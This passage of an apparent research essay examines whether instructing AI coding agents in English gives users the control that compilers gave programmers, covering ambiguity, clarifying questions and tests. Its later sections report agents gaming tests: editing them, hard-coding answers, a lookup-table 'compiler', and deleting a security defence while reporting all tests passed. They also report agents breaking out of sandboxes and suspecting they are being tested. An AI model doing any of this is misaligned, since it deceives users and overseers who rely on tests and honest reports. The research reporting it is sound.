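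Van Doren then concludes that a model would be no more trustworthy if it always gave the same answer to the same prompt. In the checkout example above, if the shopkeeper wants orders of exactly £100 to qualify, the model gets this wrong nine times in ten at temperature 1 and every time at temperature zero. Van Doren suggests making a model repeatable with temperature zero or a fixed random seed, but admits that neither always works. The Feynman experiment confirms this caveat but doesn't weaken the argument, since a repeatable model that gave a false birthplace once would give it all 1,000 times.

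Bjarnason and colleagues found that one model, DeepSWE-preview, did worse at temperature zero. With their own simple agent software, it fixed 20.4% of the bugs at temperature zero and 31.4% at temperature 1. Another model, Devstral-2, did equally well at temperature zero and at its usual low temperature.

Van Doren thinks the important difference is that programming languages have semantics and prompts don't. Chlipala takes a similar view in *Automatic Programming Should Be More Like SQL*, arguing that getting a different program each time is fine if every program that meets the specification is acceptable. SQL, the standard language for querying databases, already works like this. If a query for all orders over £100 doesn't specify how to sort them, the database can list them in whichever sequence is quickest. Variation can even be welcome, because the next version may be faster. Chlipala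 makes exceptions for scientists who need to reproduce an analysis exactly, and for security, where an attacker may learn something from a choice that the specification left open.

These arguments refute the simple form of the objection. Something other than determinism kept programmers in control, and making language models deterministic wouldn't provide it. But Chlipala's condition is hard to meet. The shopkeeper's one-line request allows checkouts that the shopkeeper would refuse to use, so it matters a great deal which one the AI produces.

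### Reliable systems from unreliable parts

Haldar, who proposed that language models are compilers, argues in *But LLMs are not deterministic!* that engineers have always built reliable systems from unreliable parts. The timing of threads, caches and memory management is unpredictable in an ordinary computer, but programmers still get predictable results. Haldar thinks they can do the same with language models by writing clear specifications, testing the output, and feeding the failures back to the model.

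A network that loses data can certainly deliver a file intact. The sender computes a short number, a checksum, from the file's contents, the receiver does the same, and if the two differ the receiver asks for the file again. This works because the receiver can tell when something has gone wrong. Suppose an AI builds a correct checkout with probability *p*, each attempt is independent, and a test misses a fraction *m* of the faulty ones. If the shopkeeper keeps asking until a checkout passes, the chance that it is nevertheless faulty is:

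(1 − *p*)*m* / (*p* + (1 − *p*)*m*)

With *p* = 0.9 and a test that catches every faulty checkout, the chance that an accepted checkout is faulty is zero. If the test misses half the faulty checkouts, the chance is about 5%, and if it misses all of them, 10%, the same as with no test. More attempts don't lower the chance, because the test doesn't detect the faulty checkouts that remain.

Results from the bug-fixing agents show how much depends on whether the user can detect a correct fix. DeepSWE-preview, with the agent software used in its training, fixed 34.4% of the bugs on an average attempt. In five attempts it fixed 52.9% at least once, but only 15.5% all five times. With five attempts at each bug, a user whose tests pick out a correct fix would get 52.9% of the bugs fixed, while a user who can't tell the attempts apart would average 34.4%.

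When no test exists, comparing several attempts may help. *Code Generation by Differential Test Time Scaling* (2026) describes a system that gets several programs from one prompt, runs them on the same inputs, and groups them by behaviour to choose one. Yang and colleagues found compiler bugs in much the same way. The method depends on the programs making different mistakes, but programs written from the same vague request may well make the same mistake.

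Paltenghi and Chandra (2026), in *AfterVibe*, report evidence on this from Meta. They had a model write a specification for each of 72 real programming tasks, based on the original developer's session, and gave each specification to fresh agents three times. They compared the resulting code on a scale where 1 means identical text. Pairs of successful versions averaged 0.89 and pairs of failed ones 0.86, from which they infer that gaps in a specification lead different agents to the same wrong solution. That is plausible, but the scores only weakly support it, because pairs with one success and one failure scored 0.84. Two programs can therefore look almost the same when only one of them works.

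Haldar's reply therefore holds wherever people can detect failures. Haldar thinks programming is an especially easy case, because anyone can run the code and compare the result with the intended outcome. The shopkeeper can do this for the discount on an order of £200, but not for a voucher rule they never thought about, because they had no intended outcome for it.

### When the program is regenerated

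Variation does no harm while people keep the program they were given. An AI-written checkout, for example, is ordinary code, and once saved, it applies the same rules to every order. Variation becomes a problem if people discard the code and have the AI write it again whenever the requirements change, as many in Silicon Valley now propose. *The Obsolescence of High-Level Code* (2026) accepts that the old and new programs "may be structurally unrelated" as long as each meets its own specification.

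Confidence gained by testing the old program then doesn't carry over to the new one. Chlipala points out that developers come to trust even the parts they didn't write by running many tests on many versions, and that they have to start again if a tool changes those parts completely. Van Doren's random compiler would avoid this problem because, wherever the source allows only one behaviour, testing one compiled file is as good as testing another. An AI builder doesn't guarantee that its programs will be equivalent in this way. Making the builder repeatable would help only when the prompt stays the same, and people usually regenerate a program because they have changed the prompt.

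Treude (2026), in *Disposable Implementations*, gives the hypothetical example of a payment service with a safeguard on retrying failed transactions, which someone had added after an incident but never documented or tested. An agent rebuilds the service from the requirements and tests, and the new version passes the tests but lacks the safeguard. More encouragingly, Treude reports that Claude Opus 5.5 rebuilt a deleted 239-line module three times and passed all 37 checks each time. The notes and checks that made this possible ran to 805 lines, more than three times the length of the module.

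Hyrum's law, named after the software engineer Hyrum Wright, holds that once a system has enough users, somebody will depend on each of its observable behaviours, whatever its makers promised. The shop's accountant may have a spreadsheet that works only because the checkout happens to list orders by date. A regenerated checkout could list them by customer, still meet its specification, and break the spreadsheet. Compiler upgrades cause the same kind of trouble for programmers who relied on integer overflow wrapping round, but regeneration can change every incidental behaviour at once.

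Chlipala's main response is that undocumented features are bad and that automation may help avoid them. Chlipala adds that when the users are other programs, a tool could check each new version against those programs' code before release. Chlipala concedes that how to do this for human users is still a research question.

### What a small edit changes

If a programmer changes 100 to 150 in `if total > 100`, the rules of the language determine the effect. Orders above £100 and up to £150 lose their discount, and all others cost the same as before. Anything else that changes must depend on the price, and the programmer can trace where the program uses that price. If the shopkeeper instead changes "£100" to "£150" in an English request and has the AI rebuild the checkout, the new version may also round pennies or treat vouchers differently. *Local Edits, Global Ripples* (2026) puts the general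 point as "edit locality does not imply effect locality".

*Code Roulette* (Paleyes, Sendyka and colleagues, 2025) measured how much generated code changes when a request is reworded. The study introduced typing errors, synonyms and paraphrases into programming requests, gave them to four models at temperature zero, and scored the structural similarity of the resulting programs from 0 (completely different) to 1 (identical). On the study's own 22 open-ended tasks, repeating a request unaltered gave a similarity of only about 0.7, and altering 10% of it lowered the similarity to below 0.5. Well-known exercises, which the models had probably seen in training, gave much steadier results. The models are now old, and the figures don't show how often rewording changed what a program did, because programs with different structures may behave identically.

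Measurements of correctness are more informative. *PromptResponse* (2026) ran each prompt ten times on HumanEval, a set of short Python exercises with tests. Of the plain prompts, 75% gave a correct program every time and 3.7% never did, so about a fifth succeeded on some runs and failed on others with the same wording. *When Prompt Under-Specification Improves Code Correctness* (2026) found that changing the wording turned some successes into failures and some failures into successes. For 33 tasks, vaguer wording turned failure into success in at least two models without making results worse in any other, which nobody could have predicted from the meaning of the words.

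Rewording doesn't always matter much. *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (2026) tested three wordings of a request to reproduce a chart, and between 94.9% and 95.1% of Claude Sonnet 4's programs ran with each wording. But the request was simple, and the picture supplied nearly all the detail. An average can also stay the same while individual programs change, if as many get better as get worse, so a stable average doesn't guarantee that the shopkeeper's one checkout won't get worse.

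The obvious remedy is to keep the old code and have the AI edit it. *Where Did the Variability Go?* (2026) proposes this for larger programs. The model receives the existing code along with the change to the specification, and makes a targeted update so that unrelated code doesn't change. Coding agents commonly work this way already. Editing preserves the retry safeguard and the order of the accountant's list, but it also makes the old code part of the record of what the system should do, even if nobody reads it.

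Agents also sometimes rewrite the old code. *Stale Instruction Files Override the Code in Coding Agents* (2026) reports experiments in which agents worked on projects whose written instructions no longer matched the code. In 20 of 80 runs, OpenAI's Codex CLI rewrote working code to fit the outdated instructions, and in 17 of those the project's original tests then failed. Claude Code never did this, and Codex CLI stopped when the researchers added a single sentence to the instructions.

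## Stating the intent in ordinary language

The rules of a programming language determine what source code means, but no such rules exist for a request in ordinary language, such as "ten per cent off orders over £100". A request can be ambiguous, which means that readers can interpret it in more than one way. It can also be underspecified, which means that it leaves some choices to the builder.

### Ambiguity and silence

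Lahiri (2026), in *Intent Formalization*, illustrates ambiguity with a request to remove duplicates from a list of integers. Given [1,2,3,2,4], a program could keep one copy of each number and return [1,2,3,4], or drop every number that appears more than once and return [1,3,4]. According to Lahiri, a typical language model writes a function with one line, which does the first:

`return list(dict.fromkeys(numbers))`

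Suppose each order is recorded as a customer's number, and the shopkeeper wanted to find the people who had ordered only once. The program runs without errors and returns a believable list, with no sign that there was a choice to make.

Yang, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Clarity Is Not Assumed*, define ambiguity by what the resulting programs do. A request is ambiguous if it has two plausible interpretations, *I* and *I′*, and there is at least one input *x* for which they require different results:

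F_I(*x*) ≠ F_I′(*x*)

In the duplicates example, the two readings give different results for [1,2,3,2,4] but not for [1,2,3], so a test on a list without repeats would pass under both. Sometimes a single word is ambiguous. If a user asks for strings that contain a "pattern", and the pattern is `a*`, a program that treats the star as a wildcard finds "aaa", "aa" and "a", while one that looks for those exact two characters finds none of them.

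Grammar can also make an instruction ambiguous. *ClarifyCodeBench* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses the instruction to output "the square of A + B". For A = 2 and B = 3, the answer is 25 if the square covers the whole sum and 7 if it covers only A. Programming languages resolve this kind of ambiguity with rules. In Python, `A + B ** 2` always squares only B, so a programmer who wants to square the sum adds brackets.

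A request can also be unclear because it leaves something out. Suppose the shop also accepts vouchers, and a customer with a £15 voucher orders goods for £110. If the checkout applies the discount first, the customer pays 110 × 0.9 − 15 = £84. If it applies the voucher first, the total falls to £95, which is too low for the discount, so the customer pays £95. The request "ten per cent off orders over £100, and accept vouchers" leaves out which comes first, though none of its phrases is ambiguous. Yang, Hu and colleagues treat such omissions as a type of ambiguity, but omissions are harder for the person writing the request to deal with, because there is no ambiguous phrase to notice on rereading.

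A programmer can forget about vouchers as easily as a shopkeeper can. But a programmer who writes one line for the discount and another for the voucher has put them in some order, perhaps without thinking about it, and anyone who reads the two lines can tell whether the customer pays £84 or £95. If a request in English leaves out the order, the builder chooses it.

*The Specification Spectrum*, an essay on the Imperial College London website, points out that programmers have long lived with underspecification. A programmer who uses somebody else's library usually relies on a short description and a few function signatures, rarely reads the code, and may find that the library has changed within days. The essay concludes that AI has only inverted this old problem, because the human used to guess how the library behaves and now the machine guesses what the human wants. The inversion matters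 for control because a programmer who guesses about a library knows it is a guess and can run the library to check, while a person instructing an AI may not know that the instructions left anything to guess.

### A builder that never makes mistakes

Some programmers reject the compiler analogy even for an imaginary model that never makes a mistake. If someone asks this model for a note-taking app, it will produce one that works, but an enormous number of different programs would fit the request, including ones resembling Apple Notes, Notion or Evernote. The user looks at the first version, adds a sentence to the request, and repeats this until the app seems good enough. On this view, the user has become a consumer choosing among finished products. People who write an app by hand have to face each design decision as they reach it, while the model's user sees only the results.

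Choosing among products does give people some control. A user who dislikes the layout can ask for another and see whether it is better. But this doesn't work for choices the user can't see. If someone edits the same note on a phone and a laptop while both are offline, the app might later keep only the newer version, keep both, or try to merge them. Three apps that differ only in this way look the same at first. A user who picks the one that keeps only the newer version hasn't chosen that rule, and will discover it only after losing some text.

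A builder can be very good at guessing and still get something wrong if the request leaves many choices open. Suppose there are 20 open choices, and the builder has a 95% chance of matching the writer's wish on each, independently of the others. The chance of matching all 20 is 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the chance on each choice is 99%, the chance of matching all 20 is about 82%. For a 90% chance of matching all 20, the builder would need about a 99.5% chance on each.

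This calculation is probably too pessimistic. Errors tend to cluster, because a builder that misunderstands what kind of shop it is dealing with will get many choices wrong together. This makes a perfect result more likely, up to 95% in the extreme case where all the errors in the first example coincide. Many choices also don't matter to the writer. If the shopkeeper cares about only 5 of the 20, a builder that is right 95% of the time gets all 5 right about 77% of the time. But the builder may not know which 5 matter, and the shopkeeper may not know either until one of them goes wrong.

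### Dijkstra's objection

People hoped to program in English long before it was possible. According to *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models*, Jean Sammet proposed English as the programming language of the future in 1966. The best-known attack on the idea is computer scientist Edsger Dijkstra's *On the foolishness of "natural language programming"* (1979).

Supporters of the idea argued that if the machine did more of the work, people would do less. Dijkstra replied that communication between the two is also work, so the total isn't fixed, and a badly chosen boundary can give both sides more to do. Dijkstra thought experience favoured "narrow interfaces", where the two sides exchange only a few kinds of well-defined message, and English is about as wide an interface as one could have.

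Dijkstra also thought people were wrong to see formal symbols as a burden. Manipulating a formal text means following a few simple rules, which exclude a great deal of nonsense that is almost impossible to avoid in ordinary language. He thought that what people call the naturalness of their native tongue is the ease of "making statements the nonsense of which is not obvious". He supports this with a sweeping history of mathematics, in which the Greeks got stuck because they worked in words and pictures, and Europe advanced once Vieta, Descartes and Leibniz had given it symbols. Whether or not that history is right, symbols do make reasoning easier to check. Schoolchildren can check that (a + b)² = a² + 2ab + b² line by line, but few of them could do it from a sentence about the square of a sum.

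Dijkstra suspected that machines programmed in our native tongues would be "as damned difficult to make as they would be to use". They were difficult to make, but they now turn English into working software every day, and his argument about using them is still relevant. Dijkstra valued high-level languages partly because they turned many silly mistakes into error messages instead of wrong answers. For example, a C compiler rejects a program that uses a discount rate nobody has defined, so the programmer has to decide what the rate is. But when a shopkeeper asks for "a fair discount for good customers", a model can produce a checkout without the shopkeeper ever having to decide what discount is fair or which customers are good.

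This objection is narrower than the title of Dijkstra's essay suggests. *On Program Synthesis and Large Language Models* points out that existing formal specification languages are, apart from their notation, parts of English. A careful writer can therefore be as precise in English as in logic, but English has no equivalent of the compiler's error message to warn writers when they are careless.

### What structured prose adds

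A compromise is to keep the English and put it into a fixed form. The Easy Approach to Requirements Syntax, or EARS, is a template with a few keywords in capitals. The shop's discount might become:

WHILE the order total is over £100, WHEN the customer pays, the checkout SHALL take ten per cent off.

The keywords have exact meanings. WHEN introduces an event that triggers the action, WHILE introduces a condition that must hold at that time, and SHALL introduces what the system must then do. The shopkeeper's original sentence left open when the total had to be over £100. Under the template, a customer whose basket reached £120 and then shrank to £80 before payment gets no discount. But the words between the keywords are still ordinary English, so "the order total" could mean the total before or after the voucher, with or without delivery. The template also can't help with a rule that nobody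 thought to write down.

Since 2025, many people who work with coding agents have adopted spec-driven development, in which a written specification comes before the code and guides it. Tools such as GitHub's Spec Kit and Amazon's Kiro take the user through a series of documents, typically a specification, a design and a list of tasks. An agent then does the tasks. For *Spec-Driven Development as Prescribed and as Practiced* (2026), Agarwal, Singhal and colleagues interviewed 21 practitioners, eight of whom had made such tools, and read online discussions. They also collected 470,795 specification files from 73,030 public projects and examined 266 active and popular projects in detail.

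If a developer states the intent only in a chat, colleagues can't review it and the next agent can't read it. Keeping a written specification in the project solves this problem. Some interviewees found that drafting one also helped them work out what they wanted. One toolmaker said that writing a specification "clarifies the objective even to yourself", and others discovered from the agent's draft which questions they hadn't yet decided. Most said that agents worked more reliably with specifications, but they couldn't tell how much of this was due to models improving over the same period. In the online discussions, one team reported that after months of using specifications it "couldn't prove it improved the code".

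The study also found that agents wrote most of the drafts. Among interviewees who used the tools but had not built them, most read only part of the specifications or had other agents review them. In the public projects, bots wrote 68.5% of the line-by-line comments on specifications. People may have reviewed the specifications elsewhere, and some organisations had whole teams read every one. But if an agent expands two sentences into ten pages and the user skims the result, most of the ten pages record the agent's guesses. The document may specify whether the voucher comes before the discount even though the shopkeeper never decided this.

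Lahiri adds that specifications of this kind stay informal, so no program can check the code against them. Lahiri proposes that AI turn the user's intent into tests or logical statements that a machine can check.

### Whether agents notice what is missing

None of this would matter much if the builder noticed every important gap and asked about it. Over the past year, researchers have repeatedly tested whether models do this, usually by removing something from a complete request and watching what the model does.

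Users can't rely on differences between a model's attempts to reveal an ambiguous request, because every attempt may follow the same wrong reading. Richter and Papadakis (2026), in *Underspecification does not imply Incoherence*, took short Python exercises that other researchers had made ambiguous, incomplete or contradictory, and asked three models for ten programs per exercise. For between 23% and 55% of the altered exercises in the main set, depending on the model and the type of alteration, all ten programs behaved identically and were wrong. This also happened with some of the original exercises. In one, the task was to find the maximum value in a list that mixes numbers and text. Claude Sonnet 4.5's programs all returned the largest number, but the intended answer was the largest whole number.

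A model could also ask about missing details. For *ClarifyCodeBench*, Fang and colleagues deleted between one and three necessary details from each of 419 programming problems, an average of 1.65 per problem. They instructed the models to ask a question whenever the requirement was ambiguous and to write the code otherwise. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked 0.29 questions per problem, and 0.24 with extended reasoning switched on. The models date from 2025 or earlier, but a newer one did little better on the same problems. *CONTRA* (Fang, Li and colleagues, 2026) found that GPT-5.5, at a low reasoning setting, asked about only 15% of the missing details, and that 59% of its questions were about something that was missing.

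Getting a model to ask more questions is easy, but many of them are then useless. One older method found 37% of the missing details with GPT-5-mini, but only 14% of its questions were useful. CONTRA tries to filter out the useless ones by testing whether the answer would change the program. For each possible question, a model makes up two plausible answers, writes three programs for each answer, and runs all six on the same inputs. The system keeps the question only if the two groups give consistently different results on some input. For the discount, it would keep "Does an order of exactly £100 qualify?" because the two groups give different results at £100. With this method, GPT-5.5 found 37% of the missing details, and half its questions were useful. The filter can show that a choice affects what the program does, but not whether the shopkeeper cares about that choice.

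In larger jobs, many gaps become visible only once the work has begun. For *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026) planted three to five gaps in each of 300 tasks, half of them changes to real software and half database queries. One query asked for the number of "quick pit stops" in motor races without defining quick. The agents could question a simulated colleague, who answered only questions aimed directly at a gap. On the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6's questions covered 61% of the gaps when it had the whole working environment and 11% when it had only the text of the request. A person who looks for gaps by reading a request in advance is presumably at a similar disadvantage.

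Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *SWE-Clar*, tested newer models on 100 tasks based on jobs from the freelance site Upwork, each of which had earned a freelancer at least $4,000. The agents first questioned a simulated client, who knew the full requirements, and then built the software without further help. The best of the nine models, GPT-6 Astra, built software that passed every acceptance test in 67 tasks. The table compares some of the models' results with different amounts of information.

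| Model and tasks | Could not ask | Could ask | Had all the details from the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna, freelance jobs (Li and colleagues) | 6% | 49% | 75% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash, freelance jobs (Li and colleagues) | 5% | 39% | 71% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, database queries (Trinh and colleagues) | 5% or less | 39% | 91% |
| Claude Opus 4.6, software changes (Trinh and colleagues) | 5% or less | 9% | 69% |

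The first column makes guessing look worse than it is. Trinh and colleagues kept only tasks that agents almost never passed by guessing. In the freelance tasks, the software had to use agreed input and output formats, so an agent that guessed a different format failed even if a real client would have been happy with the result. The gap between the last two columns is more informative, because these agents could ask questions and still did much worse than when they had everything from the start. Li and colleagues told their agents to clarify important details, so their results don't show how often agents would ask unprompted.

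Even an agent that asks questions can misunderstand what the client wants. Li and colleagues quizzed each agent on the requirements after its conversation with the client. Depending on the model, agents gave wrong answers about 2.8% to 6.4% of the requirements that the client had fully explained. Chen, Zhong and colleagues (2026) found in *Don't Guess, Just Ask* that the result also depends on who answers the questions. They tested six models on 341 requests for whole games, apps and websites, using simulated users modeled on real conversations between developers and agents. Conversations with vague users were longer and yielded less than those with expert users. Other users changed their minds during the conversation, so new requirements often emerged late. Asking questions improved both the written requirements and the software, but the models that asked the best questions didn't always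 write the best requirements.

Agents may prefer to guess because of how they are tested and trained. Trinh and colleagues point out that the usual coding tests give an agent that guesses correctly the same score as one that asks first. *TestJack* (2026) suggests that agents may even recognise an unstated requirement and skip it, since training that rewards passing tests gives no credit for behaviour the tests don't cover. If so, different training should help, and there is some evidence that it does. Trinh and colleagues trained a fairly small model with rewards for asking relevant questions that covered the missing information. It asked better questions and completed more tasks, including kinds it hadn't trained on. The low figures therefore reflect how companies have trained agents so far, and may improve quickly.

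### The reply from inferred intent

Supporters of the analogy can answer that this holds AI to the wrong standard, because clients don't tell human contractors everything either. In the Upwork conversations that Li and colleagues studied, the clients' first requests were incomplete. Of the requirements that came out later, an average of 69% appeared in the first quarter of the conversation. The clients still got software they were willing to pay thousands of dollars for, because a good contractor knows what such clients usually want, looks at how the business works, and asks about the rest.

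Unlike a compiler, a capable AI builder can read the shop's terms and conditions, find the sentence "vouchers are deducted after any discount", and charge £84 without asking anyone. It may therefore serve the user better than a compiler would. When programmers compiled Google's Native Client, the compiler followed the rules of C and removed a safety check. A builder that understood what the programmers wanted would have kept it. A builder's guesses are often good even without evidence from the project. For example, most people who ask a program to remove duplicates probably want to keep one copy of each.

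Lahiri argues that this gives models too much credit, because human developers resolve ambiguity through conversation and knowledge of the field, whereas a language model matches patterns in its training data without any grounding in what a particular user wants. This claim seems too strong for agents that can read a company's files and question its staff. Experiments on how well agents infer intent from a project have had mixed results so far. *A Unified Issue Resolution Benchmark for Requirement Clarification, Planning, and Code Generation* (2026) compared what agents worked out before changing existing software with what they needed to know. They were best at the purpose and scope of a change and weaker on details such as what the data meant, and the voucher rule is a detail of this sort. OpenAI's Codex picked up about 42% of the relevant information about data.

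Better models also can't infer intent that doesn't exist, and the shopkeeper may never have thought about vouchers. Most experiments hide this problem because their test suites fix the right answer in advance. *Pinning Decisions Before Failure* (2026) instead uses tasks with two defensible solutions and counts neither as wrong. When the shopkeeper faces such a choice, a builder may well predict correctly what the shopkeeper would say. But the shopkeeper can make the decision only if the builder asks, or at least reports what it assumed. Even then, the two may misunderstand each other, and researchers have developed ways to confirm that a builder has read a request as its writer meant it.

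The contractor reply is a good defence of handing work to AI, but accepting it means giving up the compiler analogy. In that analogy, programmers kept control because what they wrote determined what the program did. A client's brief doesn't determine what the software does, so the client depends on the contractor to guess sensibly, to recognise which guesses are too important to make alone, and to be honest about the ones already made. If the contractor fails at these, a client who writes as clearly as English allows can still get the wrong software.

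Someone who states their intent to an AI in English depends on the AI's judgement in the same way. They may well be in control, but seventy years of reliable compilers are no evidence of that, because compilers never had to exercise this kind of judgement. The relevant evidence is how often a particular builder correctly guesses what its users want, and how often it asks when it should. Those figures vary between models and kinds of work. They can also change when the company updates the builder, so one that asked about vouchers last month may assume an answer this month when given the same request.

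## Checking what was built with tests

People who leave choices to a builder need a way to find out what the builder chose, and most rely on tests. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) argues that agents now write more code than any developer can review, so the automated test suite is often the only oversight left.

### What a test suite settles

A test suite is a partial specification. It amounts to a list of inputs and expected results, (*x*₁, *y*₁) to (*x*ₙ, *y*ₙ), and a program *P* passes if *P*(*x*ᵢ) = *y*ᵢ for every pair on the list. Every other input is left open. Suppose the shopkeeper's tests are that an order of £50 costs £50 and an order of £200 costs £180. All four of these checkouts pass:

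| Checkout | £50 | £200 | £100 | £120 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Discount if total > 100 | £50 | £180 | £100 | £108 |
| Discount if total >= 100 | £50 | £180 | £90 | £108 |
| Discount if total > 150 | £50 | £180 | £100 | £120 |
| Discount only if total = 200 | £50 | £180 | £100 | £120 |

A third test, that a £100 order costs £100, rules out the second checkout, and a fourth, that a £120 order costs £108, rules out the last two. But a checkout that gives the discount only on orders of exactly £120 or £200 would still pass all four. However many tests there are, a program that looks up the expected answers will pass them all.

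Tests are as exact as source code for the inputs they cover. The test for £100 settles whether £100 counts as "over £100". A test that a £110 order with a £15 voucher costs £84 settles that the discount is applied before the voucher. A shopkeeper can write both without knowing programming. Such tests give real control, but only over cases that somebody thought of.

### What a pass shows about other inputs

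Random tests can give evidence about cases that nobody thought of. Suppose the checkout charges the wrong price on a fraction *p* of the shop's orders, and a tester picks *n* orders independently at random. The chance that all *n* prices are right is (1 − *p*)ⁿ, which is about 4.9% when *p* = 1% and *n* = 300. So if the checkout were wrong on at least 1% of orders, 300 correct prices in a row would happen less than one time in twenty. A tester who sees no failures in 300 tests can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 1%.

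For other numbers of tests, we solve (1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05. When *p* is small, the natural logarithm of 1 − *p* is close to −*p*, and the logarithm of 0.05 is about −3, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. It also gave the limit of three in a million for Regehr's random tests of CompCert.

The limit applies only to inputs like those tested. Suppose one order in 1,000 uses a voucher and the checkout gets all of these wrong. The chance that 300 random orders include no voucher is 0.999³⁰⁰, or about 74%, so the checkout will probably pass. The tester's conclusion is still true, because the overall failure rate is only 0.1%. But if the shop then sends every customer a voucher, the failure rate will rise sharply, and the tester won't be able to see this from the old results.

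The rule applies only to random tests, so it gives no figure for tests that people choose by hand. Those can still be more useful than random ones. An order of exactly £100 may turn up once in a thousand orders, but a tester who suspects a problem there can try it first. The rule also works only if someone knows the right price for all 300 orders and nobody has adjusted the checkout to fit them.

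### A builder that can see the tests

A compiler translates source code without using the tests, so they have no influence on the compiled program. A coding agent usually has access to the tests, runs them, and edits the code until they pass. It could therefore stop at any of the four checkouts in the table, because all of them pass.

This weakens the case for simply repeating attempts until one passes. The earlier calculation of how often an accepted checkout is faulty assumed that the tests miss a fixed fraction of faulty programs. But that fraction rises when an agent repairs whatever the tests detect, because a growing share of the remaining faults are ones the tests can't detect.

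Zhao and colleagues measured the effect on 30 large programming tasks, ranging from a parser for a simple data format to an operating system kernel. The agents could see tests that checked the required features one at a time. The researchers hid a second set that combined those features in ways the written specification required. For a database, one visible test might join two tables and another might group rows, while a hidden test would do both in one query.

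The agents passed nearly all the visible tests but far fewer of the hidden ones. With Claude Code, the gap was 43 to 48 percentage points. The gap tended to be wider for larger programs, though size predicted it only roughly. The widest gap was 21 points on tasks of under 10,000 lines and 100 points on tasks of over 25,000. The models were Claude Opus 4.6, GPT-5.2-Codex and several open ones, and stronger models had smaller gaps.

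In the most extreme case, OpenAI's Codex was asked to write a C compiler. It ran the visible test programs through GCC, saved the outputs in a 2,900-line table, and wrote a "compiler" that looked up the answers. This program passed 97% of the visible tests and none of the hidden ones. Earlier in the same run, Codex had written a real compiler of 7,900 lines, which passed 53% of the visible tests and 43% of the hidden ones. The software managing the run kept whichever version scored higher on the visible tests, which was the table.

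Zhao and colleagues call the whole difference "reward hacking", which means scoring well on a measure without achieving what the measure stands for. That seems too broad, because they rarely found deliberate tricks when they inspected programs. More often, features worked separately but failed together, an ordinary bug that the visible tests happened to miss. The result is still much the same for the user, who gets software that passes the tests but is wrong.

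Showing the agent tests that combine features did not consistently reduce the difference. On the database task, the difference fell from 35 points to 9, but that task has only 11 hidden tests, so the improvement is about three tests. On the C compiler task, the difference grew by 25 points, and on several others it hardly changed.

### How often models game the tests

To separate gaming from ordinary mistakes, *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered the tests in existing coding tasks so that no correct program could pass. In one version, a test that expected the answer 4 might expect 5 instead. In the other, the suite contained both the original and the altered test, so the same input had to give both 4 and 5. The agents had instructions not to change the tests, and to stop and explain if a test contradicted the task description, so any agent that passed had disobeyed.

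When one expected answer in the tests was altered, GPT-5 passed 76% of the tasks based on large real projects, but only 2.9% of the short exercises. When the tests in the real projects contradicted each other, GPT-5 passed 54% and Claude Opus 4.1 passed 50%. The Claude models mostly edited the tests, while OpenAI's models used a wider range of tricks. Some programs checked for the test's input and returned the expected answer. Others counted how often the test had called them, so they could return 4 the first time and 5 the second, or redefined equality to make every comparison true.

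How often the agents cheated depended heavily on how the task was set up. On short exercises with contradictory tests, stricter instructions cut GPT-5's cheating rate from 92% to 1%. In the real projects, letting agents stop and ask for a human cut it from 54% to 9%, but Claude Opus 4.1's rate fell much less. Hiding the tests brought cheating close to zero, but the agents then solved fewer of the unaltered tasks. Making the tests read-only preserved performance on those tasks and stopped agents from editing the tests, but didn't stop other ways of cheating.

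Few real tasks are impossible, so these rates don't show how often an agent would game a sound test suite. But people do write wrong tests. *SpecGuard* (Biyani and Dvijotham, 2026) collected 22 from recent GitHub projects. It also shows the damage an agent can do when it trusts a wrong test. In one task with an altered test, the description asked the agent to keep a defence against attackers who hijack a user's login session, but the test could pass only if the defence was removed. The agent deleted the defence and reported that all tests passed.

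Evidence on whether newer models cheat less is mixed. *Reward Hacking*, a summary of Anthropic's tests of Claude Mythos Preview, reports that the model gamed 37.5% of a set of impossible coding problems, and 20% when told not to. The figures for the older Claude Opus 4.6 were 45% and 37.5%. But Biyani and Dvijotham report that GPT-5.6 Sol cheated on 81% of their tasks, which they altered in the same style as Zhong and colleagues. The instructions may have differed, so this doesn't show that GPT-5.6 Sol is worse than GPT-5, but it doesn't suggest an improvement either.

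Agents break the rules much less often on ordinary benchmarks, and the latest models rarely do. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) looked for passes that agents hadn't earned honestly. On one benchmark, 7 of GPT-5.5's 184 passes broke the rules, against none of GPT-6 Astra's 184. Across five benchmarks, GPT-6 Astra had one such pass in 413. By the rule of three, however, no violations in 184 passes is compatible with a true rate of up to about 1.6%.

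Claude models have improved in a related way. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) reports on Anthropic's tests in a deliberately weakened sandbox, a closed-off environment for running programs. Most of the tasks could be solved only by breaking out. Claude Mythos 5 used files or passwords from outside the sandbox in 39% of cases, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%. But Mythos 5.2 also wrote more often than earlier Claude models that it suspected it was being tested. Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict.

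Users can't count on catching an agent that cheats. Zhong and colleagues had other models read the records of cheating agents, and these models detected 86% to 89% of the cheating on short exercises but only 42% to 65% in the larger projects. In *ProgramBench* (2026), agents were given internet access and told not to cheat while rebuilding existing programs. A panel of nine AI judges decided that the three stronger models had cheated on 20% to 36% of tasks, mostly by looking up the original source code, but the judges disagreed on 40% to 57% of the tasks.

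### The Claude C Compiler

In February 2026, Anthropic published *Building a C compiler with a team of parallel Claudes*, in which Nicholas Carlini describes an attempt to control AI builders through tests. Carlini, a researcher at Anthropic and one of the creators of ImpossibleBench, set 16 copies of Claude Opus 4.6 to write a C compiler from scratch. His short specification required the compiler to optimise its output, be compatible with GCC, support several types of processor and compile the Linux kernel. He fixed a few points of the design and left the rest to the agents.

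No agent was in charge. Each picked whatever problem seemed most obvious, wrote a small file to claim it, fixed it, and merged the result into the shared code. The agents wrote 100,000 lines of Rust without internet access, over two weeks and nearly 2,000 sessions, at a cost of just under $20,000.

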